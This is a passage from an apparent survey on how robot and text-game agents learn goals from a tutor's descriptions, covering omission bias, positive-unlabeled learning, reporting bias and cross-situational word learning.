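The agent can estimate c by averaging the classifier's scores over described outcomes held out of training. These are all true, so each should score c. Elkan and Noto tried this on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with labels on only 20% of the positives. From 20 labelled points they estimated c at 0.193, and the corrected classifier was close to one trained on all the true labels.

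They also give a way to retrain the classifier by counting each unmentioned outcome partly as a success and partly as a failure. If g is the outcome's original score, the share that counts as a success is (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g). With c at 0.2, an outcome that scores 0.1 is as likely to be true as false before the agent knows whether the tutor mentioned it. If she didn't mention it, it counts as 0.44 of a success and 0.56 of a failure.

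None of this helps with the cup at the edge. Suppose the arm grasps the cup equally often in both places. About 82% of the described grasps are then in the centre, so the average score over described grasps is 0.77. Dividing by that gives 1.16 for the centre and 0.26 for the edge, which is still too low for the edge. A probability can't exceed 1, so the researcher can at least tell from the 1.16 that omission isn't random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about testing whether omission is random.

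### When omission is not random

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) allows the probability of a label to depend on some known attributes, such as where the cup is. Omission only has to be random among cases that share those attributes. If c has one value for the centre and another for the edge, dividing by it gives a score of 1 in both places.

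Those values are hard to find. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the data alone cannot determine c, because an outcome with few labels may be rare or may rarely get labeled. If the tutor says "you grasped the red cup" after 10 episodes in 100, the arm may have grasped it in only those 10, or it may have grasped it in 50 and the tutor mentioned one in five.

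Elkan and Noto's estimate avoids this problem by assuming that the data about a described outcome leave no doubt that the sentence is true. That is reasonable if the arm has a sensor in its gripper. If the arm relies on a camera and something blocks the view, grasps and near misses may look alike. The scores for described grasps then fall below c, so the estimate of c is too low and the corrected classifier accepts too many outcomes as grasps.

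A researcher can also estimate c by asking the tutor about episodes in which she didn't mention the cup. Suppose she mentioned it in 10 episodes out of 100, and the researcher shows her recordings of 30 of the other 90. If she says that the arm grasped the cup in 13 of these, it probably did so in about 39 of the 90, which puts c at about 10/49, or 0.2. Doing this separately for the centre and the edge gives the two values that Bekker and Davis's assumption requires. This takes more of the tutor's time, but far less than describing everything would.

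*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* adjusts the classifier's threshold instead of estimating a separate probability for each case. Its assumption about how labels go missing is more general than several common ones. In its experiments, this approach was faster and more accurate than existing methods.

### Treating silence as unknown

If an agent leaves unmentioned sentences unlabeled and trains only on the positive labels, it can score perfectly by accepting every outcome, so it needs a substitute for the missing negative examples.

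*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) estimates the loss on failures without any labelled failures. The agent first computes the loss as if every episode were a failure. This total is too large because it includes the successes. To remove their contribution, the agent estimates it from the successes it knows about, multiplies it by η, the proportion of all episodes that are successes, and subtracts the result.

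The method needs a value for η, which the paper fixes at 0.5 throughout. It also assumes that the known successes resemble the unknown ones. This assumption fails for the red cup, because most described grasps are in the centre. The subtraction therefore removes too little at the edge, and even with the right η, a grasp there scores only 0.36, which is better than 0.2 but still below the threshold.

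In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this method to robots that follow instructions. Their data are successful demonstrations, each recorded with one instruction, although other instructions might fit the same movements. To create failures, they pair a demonstration's movements with a different instruction that is neither too similar to the original nor too different. They also create pairs in which both the instruction and the movements come from elsewhere in the data. They leave these pairs unlabelled because some of them make sense.

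They point out that contrastive training, which treats the other instructions in a batch as wrong, also has this problem. If one recording in a batch has the instruction "lift the cup" and another has "pick up the cup", each recording counts as a failure at the other's instruction.

When the experimenters changed the task, the complete system had an average success rate of 41%, compared with 25% for imitation alone. The unlabelled pairs may have contributed little to this improvement. Adding them raised success on changed tasks from 36% to 41%, but lowered it from 41% to 38% when objects were in new positions, and the average over all 16 test conditions stayed at 64%. With 100 trials per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance. Kondoh and colleagues did not test labelling these pairs as failures, so they did not measure the harm they wanted to avoid.

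### Asking for failures directly

The most direct remedy is for the tutor to say what didn't happen. The table shows the score a successful grasp of the red cup would get under each treatment of silence, if the arm grasps the cup equally often in both places.

| Treatment of silence | Centre | Edge | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 0.90 | 0.20 | A tutor who leaves nothing out |
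| Divide by a single c | 1.16 | 0.26 | Completely random omission |
| Divide by a separate c for each place | 1 | 1 | A known c for each place |
| Leave it unlabelled | 1 | 0.36 | Random omission and a known success rate |
| Ask the tutor each time | 1 | 1 | The tutor's time |

A tutor with 192 possible sentences can't say after every episode which of them were false, so someone has to choose which ones to ask about. The flawed classifier could guide that choice. If the tutor never says anything false, real failures score close to 0, so an unmentioned outcome that scores 0.2 is probably an omission and worth asking about.

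The choice of negative examples matters because a classifier learns to reject only the kinds of failure it has examples of. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, makes this point. If every negative example involves the wrong object, the classifier may still accept the right object in the wrong place.

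Large robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turn successes into failures, which they call the inverse of hindsight relabelling. They either keep the video of a successful episode and replace its instruction with one the robot did not carry out, or cut the video short so that the task is only partly done. This produced about 54,000 examples. A real robot learned better with rewards from a model trained on the resulting dataset than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, but not as well as with rewards from people.

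Liang and colleagues explain that creating artificial failures by changing the instruction teaches a model to tell tasks apart, but not to notice that a cup has ended up on the wrong shelf. Some methods represent lost progress by playing a successful video backwards, but a robot dropping a cup doesn't look like that. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, RoboReward was good at identifying successful episodes but worst at detecting lost progress. This may be because of its training examples, but RoboReward is also designed to grade whole episodes, so it is poorly suited to judging single moments.

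A reward model trained on too few real failures accepts too much, whereas counting silence as failure has the opposite effect. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared the judgments of three reward models with those of people who had watched the same robots. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72 to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. When a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it, two of the models kept raising its reward.

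Showing one of these models videos of real failures brought its judgements closer to people's and reduced its most serious mistakes. Written descriptions of failures helped less. An agent whose tutor describes every kind of outcome collects examples of real failures as it practises.

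## Selective descriptions and the tutor's point of view

A tutor who describes every outcome gives an agent examples of both success and failure, but she may describe so much that the agent hardly practises anything she cares about. A selective tutor mentions only what she considers relevant, which gives the agent less information but also steers what it practises.

### Fourteen goals among 50,000

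In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of tutor in ScienceWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads text and acts by choosing written commands. The agent stayed in the kitchen and chose from about 800 commands at each step. The researchers wanted it to learn to freeze and boil water, so they picked 14 goals that lead up to this, from opening the freezer to making steam. Each goal was a phrase that could appear in the game's description of the room, such as "a substance called water".

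The tutor was a program that looked for these phrases in each episode. The selective version reported only the 14 goals, while the exhaustive version reported everything the agent had brought about. A third agent received the 14 goals as instructions but no descriptions. The scores are averages over ten runs and count only the 14 goals. The hard goals require the agent to get some water first.

| Tutor | What the agent replayed | Score, all 14 goals | Score, hard goals |
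|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Every goal equally often | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Selective | Goals with more stored steps more often | 50.3 | 17.2 |
| None | Single steps, not grouped by goal | 4.2 | 0 |
| Exhaustive | Every goal equally often | 0 | 0 |

The agent without descriptions had almost nothing to learn from. An agent that acted at random for 800,000 steps, the length of a full training run, never reached 10 of the 14 goals.

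The agent with the exhaustive tutor had the opposite problem. It collected about 50,000 goals, many of them about containers nested three deep. It picked from this list at random when choosing what to attempt and what to replay, so the 14 goals got about 0.03% of its practice. The agent with the selective tutor replayed only steps that concerned those 14 goals.

The test covered only what the selective tutor talked about, so an agent that had become an expert at nesting containers would also have scored 0. Teodorescu and colleagues also stopped the exhaustive run after 400,000 steps, half the usual length. More training would probably not have helped much, since the list of goals kept growing, but nobody tested this. The experiment shows that a tutor's choice of what to describe steers what an agent learns. It leaves open how much the agent with the exhaustive tutor learned about things the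 researchers did not care about.

IMAGINE did well with an exhaustive tutor, but its designers had already done the selecting when they wrote that tutor's small grammar.

The second row of the table suggests another way to deal with a talkative tutor. The agents in the top two rows heard the same kind of descriptions, but the one that replayed rare goals more often did much better. A tutor could perhaps describe everything and mark a few descriptions as important, so that the agent practises those more often. Teodorescu and colleagues did not try this, but they did give one agent 100 impossible goals to attempt alongside the 14, such as making substances with invented names. It scored 67.7, which was not significantly worse than 71.9. The agent never achieved the impossible goals, so they added no successes to its replay buffer. This fits the explanation that irrelevant goals do harm through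 replay, although 100 is far fewer than 50,000.

The comparison with no tutor is also flawed, because that agent differed in how it replayed its experience as well as in having no tutor. Descriptions probably account for most of the difference, since the second row shows 50.3 for an agent that had descriptions but a less helpful form of replay.

### Naming bad outcomes

A tutor may prefer to praise successes and keep quiet about accidents. Chan and colleagues tested this in a grid of 81 squares, with three coloured target squares and either three or six squares of lava. Reaching a target or lava ended the episode. They compared several kinds of tutor, all of them programs:

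- An optimistic tutor speaks only when the agent reaches a target.
- A knowledgeable tutor describes whatever happened, including "Reach red lava".
- A discouraging tutor supplies negative examples by naming a target that the agent did not reach.
- A pessimistic tutor speaks only when the agent has done something undesirable.

An agent with an optimistic and a discouraging tutor reached the right target 83% of the time in a grid with three squares of lava, but only 63% of the time with six. When a knowledgeable tutor replaced the optimistic one, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time in both grids. These figures come from only two runs each, but Chan and colleagues have a plausible explanation. With more lava, more episodes end in lava, and the optimistic tutor says nothing positive about those, while the knowledgeable tutor can describe episodes whether or not they end in lava.

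The agent seems to have lacked practice in steering towards a named square, which it can get from lava as well as from targets. To test this, Chan and colleagues trained agents for five million frames with only the pessimistic tutor, then switched to the optimistic and discouraging pair. These agents learned to reach the targets faster than agents without the early training. In the grid with more lava, they learned as fast as agents with a knowledgeable tutor. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had five million extra frames of experience, but the pessimistic tutor had never praised them for reaching a target.

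When a tutor describes an agent's accidents, the agent also learns to repeat them on request. If it steps into red lava and the tutor says so, the agent stores the episode as a success at "Reach red lava" and trains on that goal just as it trains on the targets. Chan and colleagues scored only requests for targets, so they did not report how reliably their agents reached lava when asked to. Similarly, a tutor who complains "you knocked over the jug" is training a robot arm to knock over jugs on request.

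If the agent acts only on instructions, this matters only when someone gives a bad instruction. But an agent that chooses its own goals from the sentences it has heard may practise knocking over jugs without being told to.

The tutor can avoid this by staying silent, but the agent then gets less practice, as the fall to 63% shows. The agent could instead train on every description but attempt only approved goals. Chan and colleagues did this by drawing instructions from the three targets while the agent learned from all eight sentences in the tutor's vocabulary. But someone has to write the list of approved goals, and the list doesn't stop a person from asking for lava.

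The tutor could also describe an episode that ends in lava as a failure at "Avoid any lava", which is already in the vocabulary. The agent would then have a phrase for the safe behaviour, provided that the tutor also uses it when the agent avoids lava. A designer might also use the unwanted skill for safety. Because the agent has learned which actions lead to red lava, a separate rule could block actions with a high estimated value under "Reach red lava". Chan and colleagues tested neither idea.

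### The same behaviour from different points of view

The selection in both experiments was among outcomes, but a tutor also chooses which true things to say about a single outcome. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of this choice in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*. They first trained an agent to lift things in a simulated home by imitating people, leaving out every recording that mentioned the test objects or colours. The agent then ran for about 10,000 episodes in a room with a plane, a racket, a chair, a table and a basketball, lifting whatever it happened to lift. Each object was a different colour, and the colours changed between episodes.

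The tutor was Flamingo, a vision-language model. The researchers gave it the last image of every episode twice, once with the question "What is this object?" and once with "What color is this object?" They then trained one agent on each set of answers by self-imitation. An episode with a green chair became an example of "lift a chair" for one agent and of lifting something green for the other.

| Request | Before retraining | With Flamingo's descriptions | With perfect descriptions |
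|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object by name | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Lift an object by colour | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |

Picking objects at random would give 20%. The two agents learned from the same movements in the same rooms, and their tutors' descriptions were equally truthful. One extra word in the tutor's prompt determined whether an agent learned shapes or colours.

Sumers and colleagues then used the tutor to teach an agent one person's preferences. They told Flamingo what a fictional user, John Doe, liked, gave it three example images of each of ten objects, and asked of each episode, "Would John Doe like this?" They turned the answers into instructions to lift something John Doe likes or hates. When John Doe liked food and disliked toys, the agent succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When he liked only some items in each category, such as robots and carrots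 but not cars or grapes, success fell to 64.2%. A model tutor apparently conveys preferences more accurately when they follow categories the model already has, so the agent may learn a more conventional version of a person's unusual interests.

Every instruction included John Doe's name, so it was obvious whose tastes the agent had learned. If the tutor had written "a nice object" instead, the agent could have learned the same preferences without any sign that they belonged to one person.

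In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) left much more of the choice to the tutor. Their agent, LMA3, starts with no goals in a text-based kitchen with seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. After each episode of 25 steps, a version of ChatGPT lists up to ten things the agent achieved, and a second query checks the list. The agent adds the confirmed descriptions to its goals. In 10,000 episodes it collected about 9,000 goals, including "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" and less useful ones such as "waste food".

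People influenced these goals through the examples in ChatGPT's prompt. One version of the prompt had 11 plain examples, such as "roast a white onion". The other had 11 more elaborate or abstract examples, such as "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". Over five runs, the second prompt led to a lasting increase in the variety of goals. More of them combined several actions or involved counting. Words for whole categories, such as "ingredient" and "container", also became slightly more common.

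Eleven phrases thus changed the nature of thousands of goals. Some of the extra variety may be only in the wording, because the researchers measured variety largely by counting different descriptions and different first words. They point out that "grab" and "pick up" can refer to the same action.

LMA3 could handle thousands of goals because, unlike the agent in ScienceWorld, it stored the shortest sequence of actions that had achieved each goal. A new goal therefore took no practice away from an old one. This works only because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode and nothing in it happens by chance. An agent that trains one network for all its goals has to divide its practice among them, so it matters more that its tutor is selective about what it describes.

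### What people leave out

A prompt makes the tutor's selection explicit, but people select by habit. This produces reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". People wrote about someone winning a race more than six times as often as losing one, although most races have more losers than winners.

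Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people mention what they value or find interesting and leave out what a listener could infer. People don't say that they paid for a book and then owned it. They leave out even an unusual fact, such as a scratch on someone's arm, if it doesn't matter.

Colour is a well-studied case. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* (2015) describes an experiment in which 31 Dutch speakers identified one of six pictured objects for a partner. Naming the object was always enough to identify it, but speakers mentioned its colour 75.3% of the time when the colour was unusual, as with a yellow tomato, and 14.3% of the time when it was typical. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports a similar pattern in written text, where objects with one typical colour appear with a colour word less often than other objects.

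Suppose a tutor with the same habit describes what a robot arm grasps, mentioning the colour of 14% of the bananas and 75% of the yellow tomatoes. Without IMAGINE's rebalancing, a classifier that counts a goal as failed whenever the tutor doesn't mention it would accept the tomatoes but not the bananas. "Grasp something yellow" would come to mean grasping a yellow thing of a kind that isn't usually yellow. Self-imitation would distort the meaning less. If nine in ten of the yellow things the arm grasps are of a kind that is usually yellow, 63% of its examples for the phrase would still involve such things.

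Descriptions of accidents should have the opposite bias. A tutor will probably mention a broken jug almost every time and an intact one almost never. The agent would then have a well-practised phrase for breaking the jug and none for keeping it whole. If it picks its own goals from what it has heard, it is worse off than Chan and colleagues' agents, whose tutor at least had a sentence for avoiding lava.

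In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that image captions seldom mention position, number, negation or time. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one large web collection contain useful information about position. A caption writer has little reason to say that a cat is to the left of a dog, or that there are no parrots. But an arm needs these kinds of words to follow an instruction such as "put the cup to the left of the plate before pouring, and don't spill".

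Asking for them helps. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions, including those from two existing datasets, COCO and PixMo. The table shows the percentage of captions with each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, which asks for none of the four | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| PixMo, which asks for position and number | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
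| New instructions that ask for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Asking people for one kind of information did not reliably get them to include other kinds, and asking for longer captions mostly produced more of what they already mentioned. The designer of a learning agent therefore has to know beforehand what the tutor is likely to leave out. Captions written by language models had similar gaps, so using a model as the tutor does not remove the problem.

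Some gaps in a tutor's descriptions need not change what a word means to the agent. Kamath and colleagues point out that a black shoe and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look so different that examples of one don't help much with the other. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that large language models came much closer than small ones to people's judgements of the typical colours of objects, even though they had learned from text alone. An agent might therefore learn "yellow" from tomatoes and apply it to bananas, unless it treats every description that omits a banana's colour as evidence that the banana isn't yellow.

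No experiment with agents appears to have tested these predictions. The tutors in the experiments above were programs or models, and none of the researchers compared typical with unusual cases. The nearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra (not the Misra who worked on hindsight instructions), Zitnick and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on about 80,000 photographs, using people's captions as labels. They explain that an ordinary classifier learns to leave out the same things people do.

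Their solution was to split the prediction in two. Let v be the probability that something is present in an image, r₁ the probability that people mention it if it is, and r₀ the probability that they mention it if it is not. The probability of a mention is then:

h = r₁ × v + r₀ × (1 − v)

The network estimates all three from the image, but only h has to match the captions. For a picture of bananas, it can combine a high v for "yellow" with a low r₁. This works like dividing by the rate of mention, except that the rate can differ from one image to the next. The method predicted caption words better, raising average precision from 34.0% to 36.3% in one comparison. It also recognized objects better when the researchers checked against complete labels.

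Like other ways of estimating the rate of mention, this one needs a starting assumption. For the first half of training, the network is trained as if people mention exactly what is present. An agent could similarly separate what its tutor noticed from what she thought worth saying.

The prediction would not be hard to test directly. Two truthful tutors could describe the same episodes, one mentioning every colour and the other only unusual ones. The researcher would then ask each tutor's agent for something yellow, with a banana and a yellow tomato equally within reach.

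### Finding the tutor's interests in the agent's goals

Someone chose what each of these agents would hear about. In ScienceWorld, the researchers picked 14 goals, and in Sumers and colleagues' experiments, they wrote the question. For LMA3, they gave ChatGPT 11 examples, and it generated the descriptions. A human tutor describes what seems worth mentioning to her, usually without thinking of it as a choice.

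An agent that sets its own goals still chooses among the ones it has heard. Choosing well can help a lot. In ScienceWorld, an agent that explored further after each attempt scored 77.8, and letting it concentrate on goals it reached about half the time raised its score to 87.3. But all of its goals still came from the researchers' set of 14 goals.

According to Sigaud and colleagues, a tutor can steer such an agent by influencing how it represents goals or which goals it samples for practice. Selective description influences both, and the agent has no record of what the tutor chose not to say. The agent's later users may have different interests from the tutor's, so its designer needs a way to find out what the tutor left out.

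One way is to compare what the agent has done with what the tutor has mentioned. Colas and colleagues did something close to this with LMA3. They listed 69 ordinary kitchen goals, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato, and wrote a program to recognise them. After the agent's training, they used the program to relabel its stored action sequences. With the new labels and no further practice, the agent's success rate on the 69 goals rose to 98%. It had already done nearly everything on the list, but ChatGPT had sometimes described other things or failed to name the goal properly.

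A designer could turn this into a routine check by calculating how often the tutor mentions each goal when it happens. If she mentions nine spills in ten but only one in a hundred cups placed to the left of a plate, she clearly cares more about spills than about which side of the plate a cup is on. However, the check covers only the goals on the designer's list, which reflects the designer's own interests.

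A second tutor can also describe the stored episodes, without any new behaviour from the agent. The designer would train a separate agent on each tutor's descriptions and give both agents the same requests. Sumers and colleagues' two prompts show how much such agents can differ. If the agents responded differently to "tidy the table", that would point to a difference between the tutors, as long as repeated training runs with the same tutor gave consistent results. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two tutors who both leave out the colour of bananas will produce agents with the same gap. At least one tutor therefore needs instructions to mention what people normally don't.

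## Ambiguous descriptions and how learners settle them

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an anthropologist trying to learn an untranslated language. A speaker points towards a field with a rabbit in it and says "gavagai". Yu and Smith (2007) explain in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* that the word could refer to the rabbit, its ears, the grass or the field, and that the anthropologist can't tell which from this one scene.

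Suppose a robot arm lifts a yellow banana and the tutor says "zem", a word that is new to the arm. The word could name the fruit, the colour, the lifting or the height the banana reached. The description is true, but it doesn't settle which of these the arm should practise. If someone later asks for a "zem", the arm might fetch a banana, fetch something yellow or lift whatever is nearest.

An instruction can also be ambiguous, even when the arm has learned every word in it. If someone says "lift the blue cup" and there are two blue cups on the table, the arm has to infer which outcome the speaker wants. When the tutor uses "zem" to describe an outcome the arm has just produced, the arm has to infer what the word means. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the word means m is proportional to P(d | e, m) × P(m), where P(d | e, m) is the probability that the tutor would use description d for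 outcome e if the word meant m.

Guessing a word's meaning wrong spoils every later attempt at a goal that contains the word, whereas misreading an instruction spoils only one attempt.

### Comparing episodes

The arm can narrow down the meaning by comparing several episodes, which psychologists call cross-situational learning. Suppose the tutor says "zem" whenever the word is true of an episode.

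| What the arm does | Banana? | Yellow? | Lifted? | Ends up high? | Does the tutor say "zem"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts a yellow banana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifts a yellow sponge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lifts a red cup | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes a yellow banana along the table | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The sponge rules out "banana" and the cup rules out "yellow". But lifting and height have the same answer in every row, and more lifts would not separate them, because the arm has never produced an outcome where the two meanings differ. The tutor's words are fine here, whereas the singular-value condition fails when a tutor describes different outcomes in the same way.

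It could do so by pushing a cup up a ramp, so that the cup ends up higher without being lifted. It could also lift a cup and put it back down, but this helps only if the agent judges the whole sequence of events. IMAGINE's classifier uses the final state and how it differs from the starting state, and there is no difference when the cup is back in its place. For such an agent, "lift" can mean only that something ends up higher.

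Some of Quine's examples involve meanings that pointing cannot separate, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its attached parts. A robot can learn either meaning without harm as long as both lead to the same behaviour, but problems arise if they call for different behaviour after training. For example, if a user puts a cup on a high shelf and asks the arm to "zem" it, an arm that learned "zem" as "height" will do nothing because the cup is already high.

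Some wrong meanings are hard to rule out even when there are cases that distinguish them from the right one. Suppose "zem" had meant banana and all the bananas were yellow. "Yellow" would be true every time the arm heard the word, so no description could count against that meaning. The arm would have to lift the yellow sponge, hear nothing, and treat the silence as evidence that "zem" doesn't mean yellow, which is safe only with an exhaustive tutor.

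The arm could instead consider how likely its evidence would be if "zem" meant yellow. If half the yellow things it lifts are bananas, the chance that all five uses of "zem" would describe bananas is 1 in 32. This assumes that the tutor is about as likely to mention the colour of a sponge as that of a banana. An error in this assumption would do little harm here, because people tend to leave out the colour of bananas, which makes that outcome even less likely.

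Researchers can design training scenes to prevent some of these problems, as Sumers and colleagues did by changing the objects' colours between episodes. An agent that chooses its own actions can also look for informative outcomes. With an exhaustive tutor, it could choose the outcome that splits its remaining candidate meanings most evenly, and so narrow 16 candidates to one in only four episodes. This assumes that it can produce those outcomes and that the right meaning is among its candidates.

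### How people keep track of possible meanings

Yu and Smith tested whether people can learn words by comparing ambiguous scenes. They showed 38 students pictures of unusual objects while a computer voice spoke made-up words, with no sign of which word went with which picture. In each of three conditions, they had the students learn 18 words. Each word came up six times, always with its picture, and training took less than six minutes. The students then heard each word and tried to pick its picture from four.

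With two words and two pictures at a time, participants learned more than 16 of the 18 words on average. They learned more than 13 with three of each and almost 10 with four of each, compared with 4.5 for guessing. Just before the test, many had told the researchers they were sure they knew none of the words.

A second experiment, with 28 students and four words at a time, compared learning 18 words with learning nine. The students learned about half the words either way, although each of the nine words came up more often. Yu and Smith explain that when there are few words, the same wrong pictures repeatedly appear with each word. If this carries over to robots, practising with more objects should help more than practising for longer with the same few.

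Smith and Yu (2007) found in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics* that infants of 12 and 14 months can also learn this way. The words in these experiments named objects, but *Seeking Meaning*, a paper on verb learning, lists other experiments in which people learned verbs and adjectives across situations. Yu and Smith mixed the pictures at random and no two always appeared together, so their experiments do not show how people deal with features that always occur together.

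Psychologists disagree about what learners remember from one scene to the next. On the gradual account, learners strengthen the link between a word and everything present when they hear it, and the right link eventually becomes the strongest. On the single-hypothesis account, they guess one meaning, keep it as long as it fits and guess again when it doesn't. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2012) argued for the single-hypothesis account in *Propose but verify*, from three eye-tracking experiments with adults. Participants who had chosen the wrong object for a word did no better than chance the next time they heard it, which suggests they had not remembered the other possible meanings.

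After the first three rows of the table, a gradual learner would have counted lifting and height three times each, yellow twice and banana once. A single-hypothesis learner that began with "banana" would drop it when it heard "zem" used with the sponge, and choose again from what it could see. It might choose "yellow", which the red cup would then rule out.

In *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) conclude that a mixture of the two accounts fits the evidence best. In one experiment they describe, people who had failed to learn certain words later learned them more easily than new ones, so they must have kept partial knowledge. Other participants clicked on the right object but also looked at wrong ones that had often appeared with the word. Some studies suggest that young children keep only one hypothesis per word, while other researchers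 think gradual learning is more common in children than in adults.

The strategy may also depend on how hard the task is. *Cross-Situational Learning* reports that people strictly eliminated meanings when there were few possibilities and relied more on frequency when there were many.

An agent with a replay buffer has enough memory to combine these strategies. Even if it keeps only one hypothesis, it can check each new guess against every stored episode, which keeps it from returning to a guess it has already ruled out. IMAGINE's classifier is closer to the gradual account, since training repeatedly adjusts the same network to fit many labelled outcomes.

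### When children hear words for actions

Adults can make the problem easier by naming what a child is already looking at. For *Joint attention and early language*, Tomasello and Farrar (1986) filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months and identified the periods when mother and child were attending to the same thing, such as a toy. The more a mother referred during these periods to objects the child was already attending to, the larger the child's vocabulary tended to be at 21 months. Children whose mothers more often referred to objects to redirect their attention tended to have smaller vocabularies.

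Those correlations can't show causation, so Tomasello and Farrar also taught new words to ten children aged 17 months. The children learned the words better when the adult named an object they were already attending to than when the adult tried to redirect their attention. This seems to favour teaching by description, because the tutor describes an outcome the agent has just brought about. However, the experiment was small and used words for objects, whereas many goal words are verbs.

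Colas and colleagues justify IMAGINE's tutor by claiming that descriptions are a key part of how parents teach language, and that parents rarely give a child a command followed by a reward. Evidence on verbs only partly supports this.

*Joint attention on actions* (Tomasello and Kruger, 1992) studied 24 children at 15 and 21 months and found that mothers most often used a verb before the action it referred to. More than 60% of their verbs were for actions they wanted or expected the child to perform, which leaves less than 40% for actions under way or finished. This suggests that a tutor who speaks only after the action is a poor model of how mothers use verbs. The figure for wanted or expected actions includes predictions as well as requests and does not measure how often a reward followed, so it is consistent with the claim that commands followed by rewards are rare.

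Tomasello and Kruger then taught a new verb to 48 two-year-olds, saying it before, during or after the action. The children learned to say the verb best when they had heard it before the action. They learned to understand it equally well whether they had heard it before or after. Hearing it during the action gave no advantage.

Hindsight is therefore not the natural default for teaching verbs, but these results don't show that it is a bad way to teach an agent. An agent that carries out requests has to understand verbs but may never need to say them, and learners came to understand verbs as well when they heard them after the action as when they heard them before it.

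Later studies complicate this. *The role of timing and prototypical causality*, by Abbot-Smith, Imai and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with children aged about two to three and a half. The children learned verbs for actions with a clear result, such as stamping a pattern on paper, best when they heard the verb after the action, but they learned verbs for actions like spinning an object better when they heard the verb beforehand. The first finding would suit a tutor who describes outcomes.

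Abbot-Smith and colleagues did not find this pattern in an experiment with 151 children aged three and five. The children watched a woman do something unfamiliar to an unfamiliar object, such as head-butting it onto the floor, and heard a sentence like "she mooped it". They then chose between a clip of the same action with a new object and one of the same object with a new action. Hearing the verb after the action did not help either age group, whether or not the action had a clear result.

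The three-year-olds chose the clip with the same object more often than chance in every condition. They apparently took the verb to name the object, although the sentence made clear that it was a verb. In the banana example, they would have thought "zem" meant banana. The five-year-olds chose correctly more often than chance only when they heard the verb during an action that continued for some time, and in that condition they were right 69% of the time.

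The children who heard the verb during the action had also heard "she's gonna moop it" beforehand, so the experiment compared hearing a verb both before and during an action with hearing it only afterwards.

Mothers may also time their verbs differently for younger children. *Verbs in Mothers’ Input to Six-Month-Olds* reports that mothers changing their babies' nappies coordinated verbs with actions in progress, though they also used some verbs for actions distant in time. Trueswell et al. (2016) found that shifting the timing in videos by even one or two seconds made people worse at identifying which word a parent had used.

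Timing may not affect a machine in the same way. A child has to connect a word with an event that may be over in a second, while a replay buffer can store the sentence and the whole episode together, whichever came first. For an agent, timing mainly changes what the tutor can say. Before an action, she can name only what she wants or expects, and the arm may then do something else. Afterwards, she can name what happened, but the agent has to work out which part of a long episode she means.

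### Three blocks and fourteen sentences

A learner can also resolve ambiguity by reasoning about why a speaker chose particular words. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested this with instructions in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulation, a robot arm has a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. Each of its three goals is to put a different pair of blocks close together. The tutor, a program, may mention only one feature of each block, its colour or its texture, which allows 14 sentences.

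A naive tutor picks at random from the sentences that fit her goal. Eight sentences fit the pair of red and striped blocks, and seven fit each of the other pairs. "Put blue next to plain" fits all three pairs, so she uses it with probability 1/8 for the red and striped pair and 1/7 for each of the others. If all three goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the first row of the table.

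| Sentence | Red and striped blue | Red and plain blue | Both blue blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put blue next to plain" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Put blue next to red" | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| "Put striped next to red" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The learner can do little more than guess the goal from "put blue next to plain", but "put striped next to red" identifies a single goal. On average, only about 37% of the naive tutor's sentences do this. A learner that guesses goals in proportion to their probabilities would be right about 64% of the time.

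A pedagogical tutor uses only sentences that fit exactly one goal, so a learner that knows what the words mean can always tell what she wants. She has two such sentences to choose from for the red and striped pair, and three for each of the others.

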